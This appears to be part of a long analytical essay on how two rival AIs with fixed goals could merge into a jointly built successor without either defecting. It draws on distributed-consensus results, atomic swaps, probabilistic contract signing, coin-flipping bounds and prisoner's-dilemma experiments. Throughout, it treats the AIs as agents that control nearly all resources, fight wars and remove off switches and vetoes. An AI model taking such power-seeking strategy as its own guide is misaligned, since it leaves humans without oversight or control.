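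In a merger, a sharp contest would make poor monitoring especially dangerous. Suppose each parent declares 50 units but one secretly has 51. That parent's chance of winning is 50.5 percent if m is 1, but about 88 percent if m is 100.

If the parents can't remove some thresholds, they could try to cross them at the same instant. For example, a device might hold the fifth share of A's key and the fifth share of B's key, and give the successor either both or neither. Neither parent could then gain by waiting for the other to go first. The parents would have to make sure that the two keys unlocked similar amounts of power and that neither parent could tamper with the device. Control would also pass all at once, so they would need to find any mistake in the successor before the device released the shares.

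## Whether the successor's activation must be a single event

A device that releases both parents' keys together would deliberately make one part of a merger sudden. Activation might be sudden whether or not the parents want it to be, because a successor seemingly must either be in charge or not. If so, the parents would still face one large step at the end, no matter how gradually they moved their resources.

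### The parts of activation

Activation combines four changes. The successor starts running, takes control of resources, and begins to act without the parents' consent, and the parents lose the power to reverse the first three changes. The four changes don't have to happen together, and the parents can make most of them gradual.

Running the successor's code is the easiest part to phase in. The parents can start the successor on a few isolated chips and give it practice problems. Some instruction has to run first, but neither parent gains by defecting at that moment, because the successor controls nothing yet and either parent can still switch it off.

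Control of resources can pass to the successor one machine at a time, with some exceptions. A root key, which overrides every other key in a system, gives its holder all the machines at once, so the parents would have to replace it with many separate keys before starting the transfer. Obligations to outsiders may be harder to divide. If A has promised to defend a third AI, or holds a licence that its issuer will recognise in only one name, that outsider decides whether part of the promise or licence can be transferred. The successor could carry out A's duties for a while with A still formally responsible, but eventually the outsider has to accept or refuse the successor as its new partner.

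The successor's independence can also grow gradually. At first it might need both parents' approval for everything, then act alone in small matters and give the parents a day to veto larger decisions. The parents can later shorten the veto period to an hour, then to a second. A veto that expires before a parent can read the decision is almost worthless, so removing it changes very little.

The power to reverse the merger depends partly on strength. In the earlier model with a loyal successor, the advantage a defector needs rises from 1 to 19 as the first nine-tenths of the resources move, so reversal becomes steadily harder instead of suddenly impossible. An off switch either works or doesn't, but the parents could still give up control of it in stages. At first either parent could use it alone, later only both together, and finally nobody. The loss of each parent's ability to use it alone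 probably matters most, because a parent that can stop the successor alone can demand better terms in exchange for leaving it running. This loss happens in one step, but it takes the same power from both parents, provided the switch is built into the successor and not located on one parent's premises.

### Why some step must settle the outcome

There is a general argument that a discrete point must exist even if every part of activation is gradual. At the start of a merger, the parents could end up merged or not merged. At the end, only one of these outcomes is still possible, so some step must have ruled out the other.

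Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) make this kind of argument precise in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. They consider computers that each start with a 0 or a 1, exchange messages, and must all decide on the same number. A configuration is a complete snapshot of the system, including every message still on its way. It is open ("bivalent" in the paper) if later events could still lead to either decision, and settled ("univalent") if they can lead to only one. Any run that starts open and ends with a decision must have a first settled configuration, and the single step that produced it fixed the result.

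A merger's outcome is unsettled as long as either parent could still back out, however unlikely that is. The settling step is therefore the last one at which anybody could prevent the merger. This supports part of the unraveling argument's first premise, that there is a last step. It doesn't support the claim that both parents know in advance which step it is, because the settling step can depend on which messages arrive first.

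The paper's main theorem is that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the computers ever reach a decision if messages can take any length of time, the computers have no clocks, and one of them might stop without warning. A run might therefore never finish, but any run that does finish must include a step that settles the decision.

The proof first shows that some starting position is open. Suppose every one were already settled, and we changed one computer's number at a time to turn a position that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1. At some step, changing a single computer's number would change the result. But if that computer stopped before sending any messages, the others couldn't tell the two positions apart, so they would have to make the same decision in both.

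Delays can then keep the outcome open. Suppose that delivering a particular message would always settle it. There would have to be some other event such that the computers decide on 0 if the message arrives before it and on 1 if the message arrives after. If the two events happen at different computers, their order can't matter, since neither affects the other. If they happen at the same computer, that computer could stop responding before either one. The others can't tell whether it has stopped or is just slow, so they must eventually decide without it. But when it resumes, the order of its two events could still lead to either result, which contradicts the decision already made. So there is always a way to deliver the message that leaves the outcome open, and repeating this can postpone the decision forever without losing any messages.

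Two parents who both want to finish a merger might therefore be left waiting. Fischer and colleagues describe a "window of vulnerability" in commit procedures of this kind, during which one unresponsive participant can hold up everyone else. A parent with its resources tied up in a half-finished merger would have reason to worry about such a delay.

The computers in the theorem have no preferences and gain nothing by stopping, so it doesn't show that activation is worth defecting on. The step that settles the outcome could be the arrival of a routine message. The theorem also doesn't rule out merging in practice. Harvard's *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, a set of lecture notes, explains that no algorithm in this model can handle every possible single failure, and that the remedy is to change the model. Two AIs would presumably have clocks and could set deadlines. They could also use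 a randomized procedure that finishes with probability 1 instead of with certainty.

The argument also depends on there being only two outcomes, merged or separate. If a successor holds 90 percent of the resources and the parents keep the rest, the parents are neither fully merged nor fully separate. They could decide to call themselves merged once the successor's share passes 95 percent, but passing that threshold needn't change what anyone can do.

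### How sudden the settling step has to be

A physical machine passes through intermediate states that an abstract model leaves out. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) starts from the old puzzle of an ass that starves because it is halfway between two bales of hay. Suppose the ass's later position depends continuously on where it starts, and that it stays put if it starts at either bale. Then for any length of time, there are starting points from which it will have reached neither bale. In general, no device can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on something that varies continuously.

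Suppose the parents build a switch that activates the successor if it has received at least 90 percent of their computing power by noon. If the amount is very close to 90 percent, the switch might still be between off and on after noon. The same problem occurs in computers when a signal arrives just as a circuit checks for it. The circuit can output a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1, which some circuits read as 0 and others as 1. In a merger, some machines might then run the successor's commands while others still ran a parent's.

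Engineers deal with this by waiting a little longer, because the chance that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If it halved every nanosecond, it would be below one in 10³⁰ after 100 nanoseconds. Lamport also mentions avoiding the discrete decision, as when someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream has half of each. A successor whose authority grew in proportion to its resources wouldn't need the switch at noon.

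### A fallback that makes refusal pointless

Even if one step settles everything, it may not tempt either parent to cheat. In 2009 Dai suggested a way to arrange this, using a successor that both parents, A and B, have watched being built. Before either parent transfers anything, they program the successor with a fallback. If B fails to transfer its resources, the successor acts exactly as A would, and if A fails to transfer, it acts exactly as B would. It pursues the compromise only if both transfer.

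The paperclip AI (A) and the thumbtack AI (B) introduced at the start can expect 48 and 32 units if they remain rivals, and 60 and 40 if they merge.

| A | B | What the successor does | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | Transfers | Pursues the compromise | 60 | 40 |
| Transfers | Refuses | Acts as A would, with A's resources | 48 | 32 |
| Refuses | Transfers | Acts as B would, with B's resources | 48 | 32 |
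| Refuses | Refuses | Nothing, because it has no resources | 48 | 32 |

If A transfers, B gets 40 by transferring and 32 by refusing. If A refuses, B gets 32 either way. So B never loses by transferring, and neither does A. B's temptation to withhold the last transfer is 32 − 40 = −8, regardless of exit costs or the size of the transfer.

A successor without a fallback would be easy to exploit. Suppose A hands over 60 units, B keeps its 40, and the successor pursues the compromise anyway. It would spend 40 percent of A's contribution, or 24 units, on thumbtacks. If the successor and B then left each other alone, 64 units would go to thumbtacks instead of 40.

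Sandholm and Wang's proof about the last transfer of ordinary goods doesn't apply here. The last parent to contribute has received nothing yet, because the successor won't work for that parent's goals until the contribution arrives.

With a perfect fallback, the parents wouldn't need to move gradually, because a single large transfer would be as safe as many small ones.

Nothing forces the parents to merge, though. If each is certain that the other will refuse, neither gains by transferring. But this deadlock is fragile, because even a tiny chance that the other will transfer gives each parent a reason to transfer too.

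### The merge game

Dai's readers worked out a more general version, a merge game that can be built on any two-player game, such as a contest over resources. Each player submits a joint plan, which specifies what both will do, and a fallback strategy for itself. If the two plans match, a joint machine carries out the plan. Otherwise, the players use their fallback strategies. A plan can involve shared randomness, so that one coin toss determines what both players do.

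The players can sustain a plan as an equilibrium if and only if it gives each of them, on average, at least its security value, which is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. If a plan offered a player less, that player would submit a different plan and play safe. Otherwise, neither player has a reason to deviate, because the other's fallback strategy can hold a deviator to its security value.

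If the security values are 48 for A and 32 for B, the parents can enforce any division of the 100 units that gives A between 48 and 68. The game doesn't determine which division they choose, so they still have to bargain.

The readers also compared this game with one in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. They gave a short proof that the two games allow the same outcomes, as Dai had conjectured.

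In the merge game as first described, nobody can hold anything back once the plans match. Dai therefore added a step in which each player decides, after the machine is built, whether to transfer its resources, and argued that this leaves the possible outcomes unchanged. The players can program the machine to use the fallback strategies if either fails to transfer. Refusing to transfer then has the same result as submitting a different plan, which neither player gains from in equilibrium.

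The argument seems right as long as a refusal puts the players back where a failure to agree would have left them. The fallback strategies can also be harsher than in the paperclip example. The successor could do whatever hurts B most instead of acting as A would. This would deter refusal more strongly, but if B failed to transfer because of a broken cable, the successor would use A's resources to punish an honest partner.

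### Where the fallback can fail

The fallback makes refusal pointless only if a parent loses nothing by going first. Suppose each parent loses 1 unit by moving its resources. A parent that transfers alone then ends up 1 unit worse off than if it had refused. A stands to gain 12 units from the merger, so it should transfer only if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 12 chance that B will. B stands to gain 8, so it needs a chance of at least 1 in 8. Mutual refusal becomes stable, because a parent that is nearly sure the other will refuse does better by refusing too.

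The successor also has to be able to act as each parent would, so it needs both parents' goals and probably their skills and military plans. Each parent has to inspect the successor, so B might learn A's secrets before transferring anything. If this raised the expected value to B of continued rivalry from 32 to more than 40, B would refuse. The parents could seal the parts that contain secrets, but each would then have to be sure that the sealed parts couldn't run unless the other parent refused.

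The parents must also decide what counts as a transfer. Suppose B delivers 39 of its 40 units and hides the last. If the successor doesn't notice, it has 99 units and spends 39.6 on thumbtacks, so B ends up with 40.6 instead of 40. If the successor does notice and the rule is strict, a single broken chip could cancel the merger. The parents could allow a small shortfall, but each would then have a reason to keep that much.

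Refusal also takes time to detect. B might say that its transfer is on the way and attack while A's resources are being transferred. To prevent this, the successor should already be running and able to defend A's resources when they arrive. The successor also needs a deadline after which a missing transfer counts as a refusal. But a deadline creates a new danger if the parents can disagree about whether B met it.

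### Whether both parents must let go at once

One reader compared a merger to two people hanging up the telephone. The reader thought neither AI could commit to the new terms until it had seen the other give up its old authority, and couldn't see how both could do this in one indivisible act.

#### The Two Generals

Computer scientists know a version of this difficulty as the Two Generals problem, or coordinated attack. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* describes two divisions of an army on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger who might be captured. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but doesn't know whether the message arrived. The second sends a reply but doesn't know whether that arrived either,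 and the sender of each further reply has the same doubt.

No number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan works after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan ensures that the generals attack together, the other general must attack even if that message is lost, so the plan works without it. The same reasoning rules out the need for the message before it, and eventually for all of them. The plan would then have to work with no messages, which is impossible because the second general wouldn't know about it.

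Like the unraveling argument, this proof works backward from a last step, but here both generals want to attack and neither would gain by betraying the other. They lack common knowledge of the attack, which would require each to know about it, to know that the other knows, to know that the other knows that they know, and so on without limit. Each message adds at most one level of this knowledge.

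Better communication helps only if it removes the uncertainty about timing. Guaranteed delivery isn't enough if messages can take arbitrarily long. Even if every message arrives either immediately or after exactly one second, each extra level of knowledge takes another second, so the generals never reach common knowledge. A shared clock solves this. If a message states when it was sent, and both generals know that it will arrive within a second, both can act one second after that time. Real clocks and networks are slightly imprecise, so in practice two parties can only guarantee that they will act within a short time of each other.

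If messages may be lost for good, the generals can't even guarantee that when one attacks, the other will eventually follow. But they can make it very likely by sending many messengers with the same order. If each of ten messengers has an independent 10 percent chance of capture, the chance that none gets through is one in ten billion.

The generals need to attack together because a division that attacks alone is defeated. A parent that transfers alone loses nothing if the fallback works, so the parents don't have to transfer at the same instant. They need only the weaker guarantee that the successor never treats one parent as merged and the other as independent.

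#### Committing in any order

Databases need a guarantee of this kind when one transaction changes records on several computers. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) explains the standard procedure, two-phase commit. Each computer first saves its changes without applying them and reports that it is prepared. Before reporting, it can cancel the transaction by itself. Once all the computers are prepared, a coordinator records the decision to commit and tells them, and they can apply their changes in any order. They don't have to act at the same moment, but if one commits, no other can cancel.

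In a merger, the parents could prepare by locking their resources so that neither can withdraw them alone. The successor would be the coordinator, and once both sets of resources were locked, it would record that the merger had gone ahead. Making that record would be the single event that settles the merger. Neither parent could defect by withholding the record, because the successor makes it.

If the coordinator fails when all the computers are prepared, the others have to wait until someone repairs it, because they can't determine which decision it made. Gray and Lamport propose using several coordinators, of which only a majority need to work, so five can tolerate two failures. Slow messages can delay the result but can't make the computers reach different decisions.

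Gray and Lamport assume that a faulty computer stops and never sends false messages. But a parent might lie about having locked its resources, or break a promise to obey the coordinator. The parents therefore need locks that work even if neither is honest.

#### Atomic swaps

People who trade cryptocurrencies have such locks. *Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability* (2025) traces the idea of an atomic swap to a forum post in 2013 and reports that traders now use it in practice. Suppose Alice wants to exchange guilders for Bob's florins, and each currency has its own blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to tamper with. The usual method has four steps:

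1. Alice chooses a secret number and publishes a scrambled version, from which nobody can work out the original. She locks her guilders in a program on the guilder ledger. It will pay Bob if he presents the secret before a deadline and otherwise return the guilders to her.
2. Bob checks this and locks his florins in a similar program on the florin ledger. It will pay Alice if she presents the same secret, but it has an earlier deadline.
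3. Alice presents the secret and collects the florins, which makes the secret public.
4. Bob uses the secret to collect the guilders.

If Alice or Bob stops before step 3, both get their money back. Step 3 settles the outcome, because Alice can't take the florins without showing Bob how to take the guilders. Bob has no reason to defect at the last step, since all he has left to do is collect his money. The swap doesn't contradict Sandholm and Wang's proof, because the ledgers hold the money as a third party would.

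*Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) extends the method to any number of traders. In one example, Alice pays Bob in one cryptocurrency, Bob pays Carol in bitcoin, and Carol gives Alice her Cadillac. Herlihy proves that nobody who follows the rules ends up worse off, except that their property may be locked up for a while. He also proves that no group gains by breaking the rules if a chain of transfers leads from each trader to every other.

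These guarantees hold only if everyone knows a limit on how long it can take for one party to publish a change on a ledger and the others to notice it. If Bob's deadline in the two-person swap were as late as Alice's, she could collect the florins at the last moment and leave him no time to collect the guilders. Bob also ends up with neither currency if his computer fails after step 3 and he misses his deadline. Zakhary, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2019) object in *Atomic Commitment Across Blockchains* that a swap isn't all-or-nothing if this can happen. In their alternative, a separate network of witnesses records whether all the payments go through or all the money goes back, so a trader who is offline for a while doesn't lose their money.

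Deadlines also give people a reason to wait. In *Failure is (literally) an Option*, Engel, Herlihy and Xue (2021) note that once Alice locks her guilders, Bob can wait and back out if they lose value against his florins, while her money stays locked. They suggest that each side put down a deposit, often about 2 percent, that goes to the other side if it backs out. The deposits need protection too, but a trader who wouldn't risk 100 coins might risk 1, and each deposit can protect a larger one. At 2 percent, a deposit covers 50 times its size, so the traders could work up from a single unprotected coin to more than 6 million in four steps. Merging parents could build up a penalty for backing out in the same way before locking anything important.

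A merger would be harder to protect than a currency trade, because ledgers control only what people record on them. Herlihy notes that the proof would fail if Carol delivered the Cadillac by drone without recording the transfer. Similarly, a ledger can list the successor as the owner of A's data centre but can't make A's guards leave. For the ledger to transfer control, the machines would have to obey whichever key it names, even if A tried to override it. The parents would also be trading for the successor's future work on their goals, which a ledger can't lock up or refund as it can currency, so they would need the fallback as well as the locks.

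The parents would also need someone to keep the ledger. Blockchains rely on many independent computers, but two AIs that control nearly everything may have none to call on. They could run the successor's coordinators on their own machines, but Gray and Lamport's method needs a majority of the coordinators to be working. However the parents divided the coordinators, at least one parent could halt the merger by switching off its share. That parent would gain nothing if the fallback then put both parents back where they started. But if it could tamper with the coordinators, it might make them record a merger before its own resources were locked.

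## Making an all-or-nothing outcome gradual by chance

Two parents may be unable to half-activate a successor, but they can agree to a 50 percent chance of activating it. If activation has to happen all at once, they could approach it gradually by raising its probability. Cryptographers developed this idea for signing contracts over a network and proved limits on how well it can work without a trusted third party.

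### Raising the odds of a binding contract

When two companies sign a contract by exchanging messages, whoever signs first is committed while the other can still walk away. Norman and Shmatikov, in *Analysis of Probabilistic Contract Signing*, credit Even and Yacobi with an early proof that two parties can't fix this by themselves without using chance.

*A Fair Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues, 1990) replaces the two signatures on a contract with a long series of partial commitments. Party A might begin by signing a message that the contract shall be valid with probability 1 percent. Party B replies with a slightly higher probability, and they take turns until both have signed for 100 percent. If both are honest, they never need a third party.

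If one party stops early, the other can take the last message it received to a judge. The judge waits until the deadline in the contract and then draws a random number between 0 and 1. The contract binds both parties if the probability in the message is at least as high as that number, and otherwise binds neither.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability rises from 0 to 1 in r equal steps, and that a binding contract changes each party's payoff by 100. When A has sent a message and B hasn't replied, B holds a promise with a probability 1/r higher than A's. B can get a ruling that A couldn't get only if the judge's number falls between those two probabilities, and the chance of that is 1/r. Withholding the reply therefore gains B at most 100/r, or 0.1 if there are 1,000 steps.

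Adding steps shrinks this gain but never removes it, because r steps that add up to 1 can't all be smaller than 1/r. The arithmetic is the same as for swapping goods in equal pieces, and an exit cost above 0.1 would again be enough for 1,000 steps. Unlike that swap, this method also works for something the parties can't cut into pieces, such as a root key.

In Ben-Or and colleagues' protocol, each message multiplies the previous probability by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount, so that whenever one party could get the contract enforced, the other probably could too. If the parties start at 1 percent and multiply by 1.1 each time, they need 50 messages, and the largest step, near the end, is almost 9 percentage points. For parties that care about the expected gain from cheating, 50 equal steps of 2 points would be safer.

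The temptation to withhold a message also depends on whether a ruling can bind only one side. In Ben-Or and colleagues' protocol it can't, so a party that still wants the contract gains nothing by withholding its last message. It can in an earlier protocol by Michael Rabin, where a third party broadcasts a random whole number from 1 to N every day. A signs a promise to be committed if the number 1 comes up on an agreed date, B replies with the same promise, and they go on to 2, 3 and so on. If B stops without answering A's latest promise, there is a 1 in N chance that A has to keep its side of the contract and B doesn't. If keeping its side would cost B 100, stopping there gains B 100/N on average. Without an exit cost, B would take this gain at the last message and the exchange would unravel.

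#### A judge that answers too soon

If the judge must wait for the deadline, a party that gets no reply may not know for a long time whether it has a contract. Norman and Shmatikov therefore studied a variant in which the judge rules immediately. They used a program that works out a cheat's best strategy and its chance of success.

The cheat, B, submits A's first message to the judge, and doing so fixes the random number. B then delays the judge's reply to A and keeps exchanging messages with A. B raises the probability by tiny amounts while A raises it by larger ones, so the judge's number most likely lies within one of A's steps. B submits each new message from A until one succeeds. When A multiplied the probability by 1.1 each time and B by 1.01, B had about a 92 percent chance of reaching a point where it could enforce the contract and A couldn't.

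The attack works because the judge in this variant stores the random number but not its earlier rulings. A judge that stuck to its first ruling would defeat the attack. Norman and Shmatikov point out that such a judge would have to store every ruling it made. This is a burden for a public service, but not for a machine that oversees a single merger.

### The disadvantage of waiting

Other procedures use a third party without using chance. In *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues studied those that are fair (either both parties get a signed contract or neither does), optimistic (the third party isn't needed if all goes well) and timely (each party can end the procedure without waiting for the other). They proved that under any such procedure, a signer that waits for a reply before calling the third party will at some point let its opponent choose whether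 the contract goes ahead.

In their example, an online stockbroker offers to sell shares at a fixed price. The buyer accepts and sets the money aside. While the buyer waits for confirmation, the broker looks for someone selling the same shares for less. If the broker finds a seller, it completes the sale at a profit. If not, it tells the third party that the buyer never replied, and cancels the sale.

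To see why this is unavoidable, suppose Alice is willing to wait and Bob is dishonest. Alice can't get Bob's signature at the start but can at the end, so some message from Bob must first give her a chance of getting it. Just before he sends that message, Bob can end the procedure because it is timely, and there would be no contract because the procedure is fair and Alice can't yet get his signature. He can still do this just after sending the message, since Alice is waiting for his next one and hasn't called the third party. But he could also complete the exchange by carrying on, so he can choose either outcome. This happens whether Alice or Bob goes first.

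In a merger, such a choice could be worth having. Suppose parent A gets 60 by merging and 48 by remaining a rival, and there is a 10 percent chance that a discovery will raise the value of remaining a rival to 70 while B waits. Being able to cancel is then worth 0.1 × (70 − 60) = 1 to A. Two AIs that wait only milliseconds for each other would give up much less. They could also try to keep the choice private. Chadha and colleagues note that a procedure can at least prevent a signer from proving to outsiders that it controls the outcome. A then couldn't get a better offer from a third AI by showing it B's commitment.

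The theorem is about procedures that don't use randomness. Ben-Or and colleagues' protocol avoids the problem partly because it isn't timely, since nobody can get a ruling before the deadline.

### Releasing secrets bit by bit

The parties could do without a judge by exchanging the valuable secrets themselves, such as the keys to their data centres, one bit at a time. Each bit halves the number of keys the receiver would have to try. If one party stops, the other is at most one bit behind and can find the key it was receiving with about twice as many guesses as the party that stopped would need.

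Even, Goldreich and Lempel designed a contract-signing protocol that ends with a release of this kind. Norman and Shmatikov found that with the original order of messages, the party that replies always gets the secrets it needs while the starting party is still one bit short. Mixing the two parties' messages more evenly reduced the starting party's chance of finishing behind from 100 percent to about 67 percent, and Norman and Shmatikov's best ordering brought it close to 50 percent. They couldn't do better because one party must finish first when messages arrive one at a time.

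One bit matters little if the parties can guess equally fast. But suppose each still needs 40 bits, which leaves about 1.1 trillion possible keys. A computer that tests a trillion keys a second can try them all in about a second, while one that tests a million a second needs almost 13 days. The faster party can stop there, guess the rest of its key, and take what the key protects long before the other party can.

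A thousandfold advantage in speed is worth about 10 bits, and a millionfold advantage about 20. The slower party could ask for that many extra bits in advance, but it would have to know the size of the gap, and the faster party has a reason to understate it. An AI might also know a better way to break the code than trying every key. Promises about probability don't have this weakness if the judge draws its number only at the deadline, because the number doesn't exist before then.

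### Flipping a coin without a judge

Two AIs with no judge could try to draw the random number themselves. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that they can't do this with perfect fairness. In each of r rounds, A sends a message and B replies. At the end each outputs a bit, 0 or 1, and each must still output something if the other quits. Suppose that when both are honest, their bits match with probability ½ + ε. Then at least one party has a practical way to bias the other's bit by at least

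ε / (4r + 1)

where the bias is the distance between one half and the chance of a particular result. If honest parties always agree, ε is ½ and the bound is 1/(8r + 2). For 1,000 rounds this is about 0.0125 percentage points.

The proof uses each party's default, the bit it would output if the other quit at that moment. Before any messages are exchanged, the defaults are independent, so if they are fair, they match only half the time. By the end they match with probability ½ + ε. Some message must therefore make a match more likely, and its sender can exploit this. Suppose A is the sender and wants B to output 0. Just before sending the message, A works out its own default. If it is 0, A sends the message and then quits, because the message makes B's default more likely to match A's. If it is 1, A quits without sending the message, and B outputs its earlier default.

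There are 4r strategies of this kind, one for each party, round and desired result. Cleve adds one more, in which A quits at the start, and shows that the biases of all 4r + 1 strategies add up to at least ε, so at least one strategy has a bias of at least ε/(4r + 1). Better encryption doesn't help, because the cheat only runs the honest program and decides when to stop.

#### Hiding the round that matters

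For more than twenty years, the best known protocol had a much larger bias, proportional to 1/√r. The parties flipped many coins and took the majority. A cheat who quit could change about one flip, which mattered only if the count was nearly tied.

*An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2009) describes a protocol that comes close to Cleve's limit by hiding which round decides the result. The two parties first run a joint computation that picks this round at random and keeps it secret from both. In every earlier round, each party receives an independent random bit. From the secret round onwards, both receive the same bit, which is the result. If one party quits, the other outputs the last bit it received.

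Quitting before the secret round gains nothing, because the bits seen so far are independent of the other party's, and after that round the other party already has the result. A cheating party must therefore quit in exactly the secret round, which it can do with a probability of at most 1/r. The other party's old bit then differs from the result only half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2r). In this version the same party always learns the result first. Choosing that party at random for each flip cuts the bias to about 1/(4r), roughly twice Cleve's minimum. The joint computation relies on oblivious transfer, a cryptographic method for sending one of two messages without the sender learning which one arrived.

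#### Unavoidable jumps

The protocol works only if neither party can tell when the result is fixed. If both can instead calculate the chance of heads after every message, that chance starts at ½ and ends at 0 or 1. Its successive values form a martingale, which means that the current value always equals the average of the possible next values. Cleve and Impagliazzo proved in 1993 that such a sequence of n steps has at least a 1 in 5 chance of containing a large jump, one of 1/(32√n) or more, as restated in *Estimating Gaps in Martingales and Applications to Coin-Tossing* (Khorasgani, Maji and Mukherjee, 2019).

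A short calculation shows where the square root comes from. In a martingale, the expected squares of the steps add up to the expected square of the whole distance travelled. The sequence always finishes exactly ½ away from where it started, so

E[Σ (Xᵢ − Xᵢ₋₁)²] = E[(Xₙ − ½)²] = ¼

If no step were ever larger than s, the left side would be at most ns². So s must be at least 1/(2√n).

In the contract protocol, the probability only rises, so every small step adds to the total. The odds of a coin flip move up and down, so the steps partly cancel and at least some of them must be larger.

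| Number of steps | Size of each step if a probability rises evenly from 0 to 1 | Size that some step must reach if the odds wander from ½ to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 points | 0.05 points |

A step of that size might be rare, but Khorasgani and colleagues show that someone who chooses well when to stop can expect a jump of at least 1/(2√(2n)) at that point, where n is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, that is about 1.1 percentage points.

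*Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (Beimel, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) explains how a cheating party can use such a jump. Before sending each message, the cheating party calculates how the message would change the odds. If the odds would jump the wrong way, it quits, and the other party falls back on a result that reflects the earlier odds. This produces a bias proportional to 1/√r, far above what Moran and colleagues allow. The two results are consistent because calculating the odds may require breaking the encryption that hides them, which ordinary computers can't do in a reasonable time.

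For two AIs, the safer figure therefore holds only if neither can break the other's encryption. The figure also depends on how many AIs are merging. Beimel and colleagues prove that when the number of parties is large relative to the number of rounds, r, all but one of the parties can conspire to bias the outcome by nearly 1/√r with a practical amount of computing.

#### When quitting means losing

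These limits matter less if the parties want opposite results and a party that quits automatically loses. In a simple protocol based on Manuel Blum's work, A seals a random bit in a kind of digital envelope, B announces a bit, and A opens the envelope. A wins if the bits match. A knows the result before B does and could refuse to open the envelope, but this gains it nothing if refusal counts as a loss. Cleve's theorem still applies, but a party that quits can bias the result only towards its own defeat.

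The envelope has to be secure. The parties also need someone to enforce the rule and to distinguish a refusal from a broken connection.

### Lotteries over control

Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, which each need at least 60 percent of the universe, show why parents might want a lottery. Dai pointed out that each AI should agree to merge only if merging gave it a chance of success close to 50 percent. They could get that chance by pooling their power, flipping a trusted coin, and building a successor with only the winner's goal.

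Suppose each AI has a 45 percent chance of winning a war, and there is a 10 percent chance that the war ruins both. Settling the outcome with a fair coin toss is better for both, because it gives each a 50 percent chance. If the paperclip AI were stronger, with a 54 percent chance of winning the war to the other's 36, they could use a weighted draw that gave it anything from a 54 to a 64 percent chance.

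The parents have to flip the coin before giving the successor its goal, or build the successor to follow the result. Under standard decision theory, a gamble between two outcomes is never better than both of them, so a successor that added up the parents' utilities would have no reason to flip a coin.

#### Who draws

If the parents have no outsider to draw the lot, the successor they are building could draw it. Each parent could give it a sealed random number, and the successor could combine the two so that the result is random if at least one parent chose honestly. Neither parent could quit after seeing that it was about to lose, because the successor would hold both numbers before opening either. But a parent that had hidden a flaw in the successor might rig the draw, so the parents would need to trust the successor as much as before.

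Another difficulty with a lottery over whether to merge at all is that if the draw cancels a merger both parents want, both have a reason to try again. A parent that expects a second attempt risks less by withholding a message in the first. The lottery deters withholding only if a cancelled merger stays cancelled, and parents that would gain from merging may find that hard to promise.

#### Whether the loser would comply

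Suppose two equally strong parents, each valuing resources in proportion to their amount, draw lots for 100 units while each still controls half. A war would destroy 20 units, so each expects 40 from fighting and 50 from the lottery. After the draw, the loser gets nothing by complying but still expects 40 from fighting, so its temptation to fight is 40, however many small steps led up to the draw. Gradual promises can make it safe to enter the lottery, but they leave a large decisive step immediately after it. This is why Powell's case for drawing lots instead of fighting requires that both sides can commit to the result.

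Revealing the result slowly would be worse. Suppose the parents decide the winner by 999 coin flips and watch the odds change. A parent does better by fighting as soon as its chance of winning falls below 40 percent, and its rival does better by fighting as soon as that chance rises above 60 percent. The chance starts at 50 percent and has to end at 0 or 100, so it must cross one of those thresholds. If the parents can still fight, the lottery will break down before it finishes.

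The parents should therefore hand over their means of fighting before the draw and learn the result all at once. They could transfer everything to a running successor that defended the pool and served neither parent until it drew the lot. Until then, each parent would still expect half on average, so neither would have a loss to resist. But the lottery only determines the successor's goals. It doesn't solve the problem of the last transfer, so the transfers would need the same protection as in any other merger, such as a fallback and a successor strong enough to fight.

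If the losing parent might still be able to resist after the transfer, the successor could keep the result secret for a while, much as Moran and colleagues hide the deciding round. It could use that time for things both parents would want, such as collecting resources and strengthening its defences. It could also publish the result in a sealed form at the start, so anyone could later check that it hadn't changed. The losing parent might still guess the result from what the successor built.

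Dividing the prize among many small lotteries would reduce what anyone could lose in a single draw. If two AIs held a separate draw for each of 1,000 regions of space, each would get about half. This suits AIs that value every region equally, but they could have divided the regions without a lottery. It would almost certainly fail the paperclip and staple AIs, because the chance that either would win 600 regions is less than one in a billion. They need one large draw, and the loser gets nothing from complying.

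## What experiments show about last steps and step size

Most of the arguments so far concern parties that reason backward without error. Economists have watched people play games with a known last round, and researchers have recently done the same with language models. These games don't involve mergers, but they show what happens to cooperation when the steps get smaller or the players can't predict the end.

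### Shorter rounds

In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), students in California played a prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs for 60 seconds at a time, changing partners after each game. A minute of mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, and a minute of mutual defection earned each player 4 or 8, depending on the version. A player defecting against a cooperator earned 14 or 18 points per minute, while the cooperator earned nothing. Each point was worth 5 cents.

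Some students chose once for the whole minute, some chose in eight rounds, and some could switch whenever they liked. The table shows how much of the minute the median pair spent cooperating after some practice.

| How often players could choose | Easiest payoffs | Hardest payoffs | All payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight times | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| At any moment | 93% | 81% | 89% |

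When players could switch at any moment, the typical pair was cooperating within five seconds and kept cooperating until the last few seconds. One player usually defected with two or three seconds left, and the other followed about 0.6 seconds later. So most players defected at the end, but defection didn't spread to much earlier in the game.

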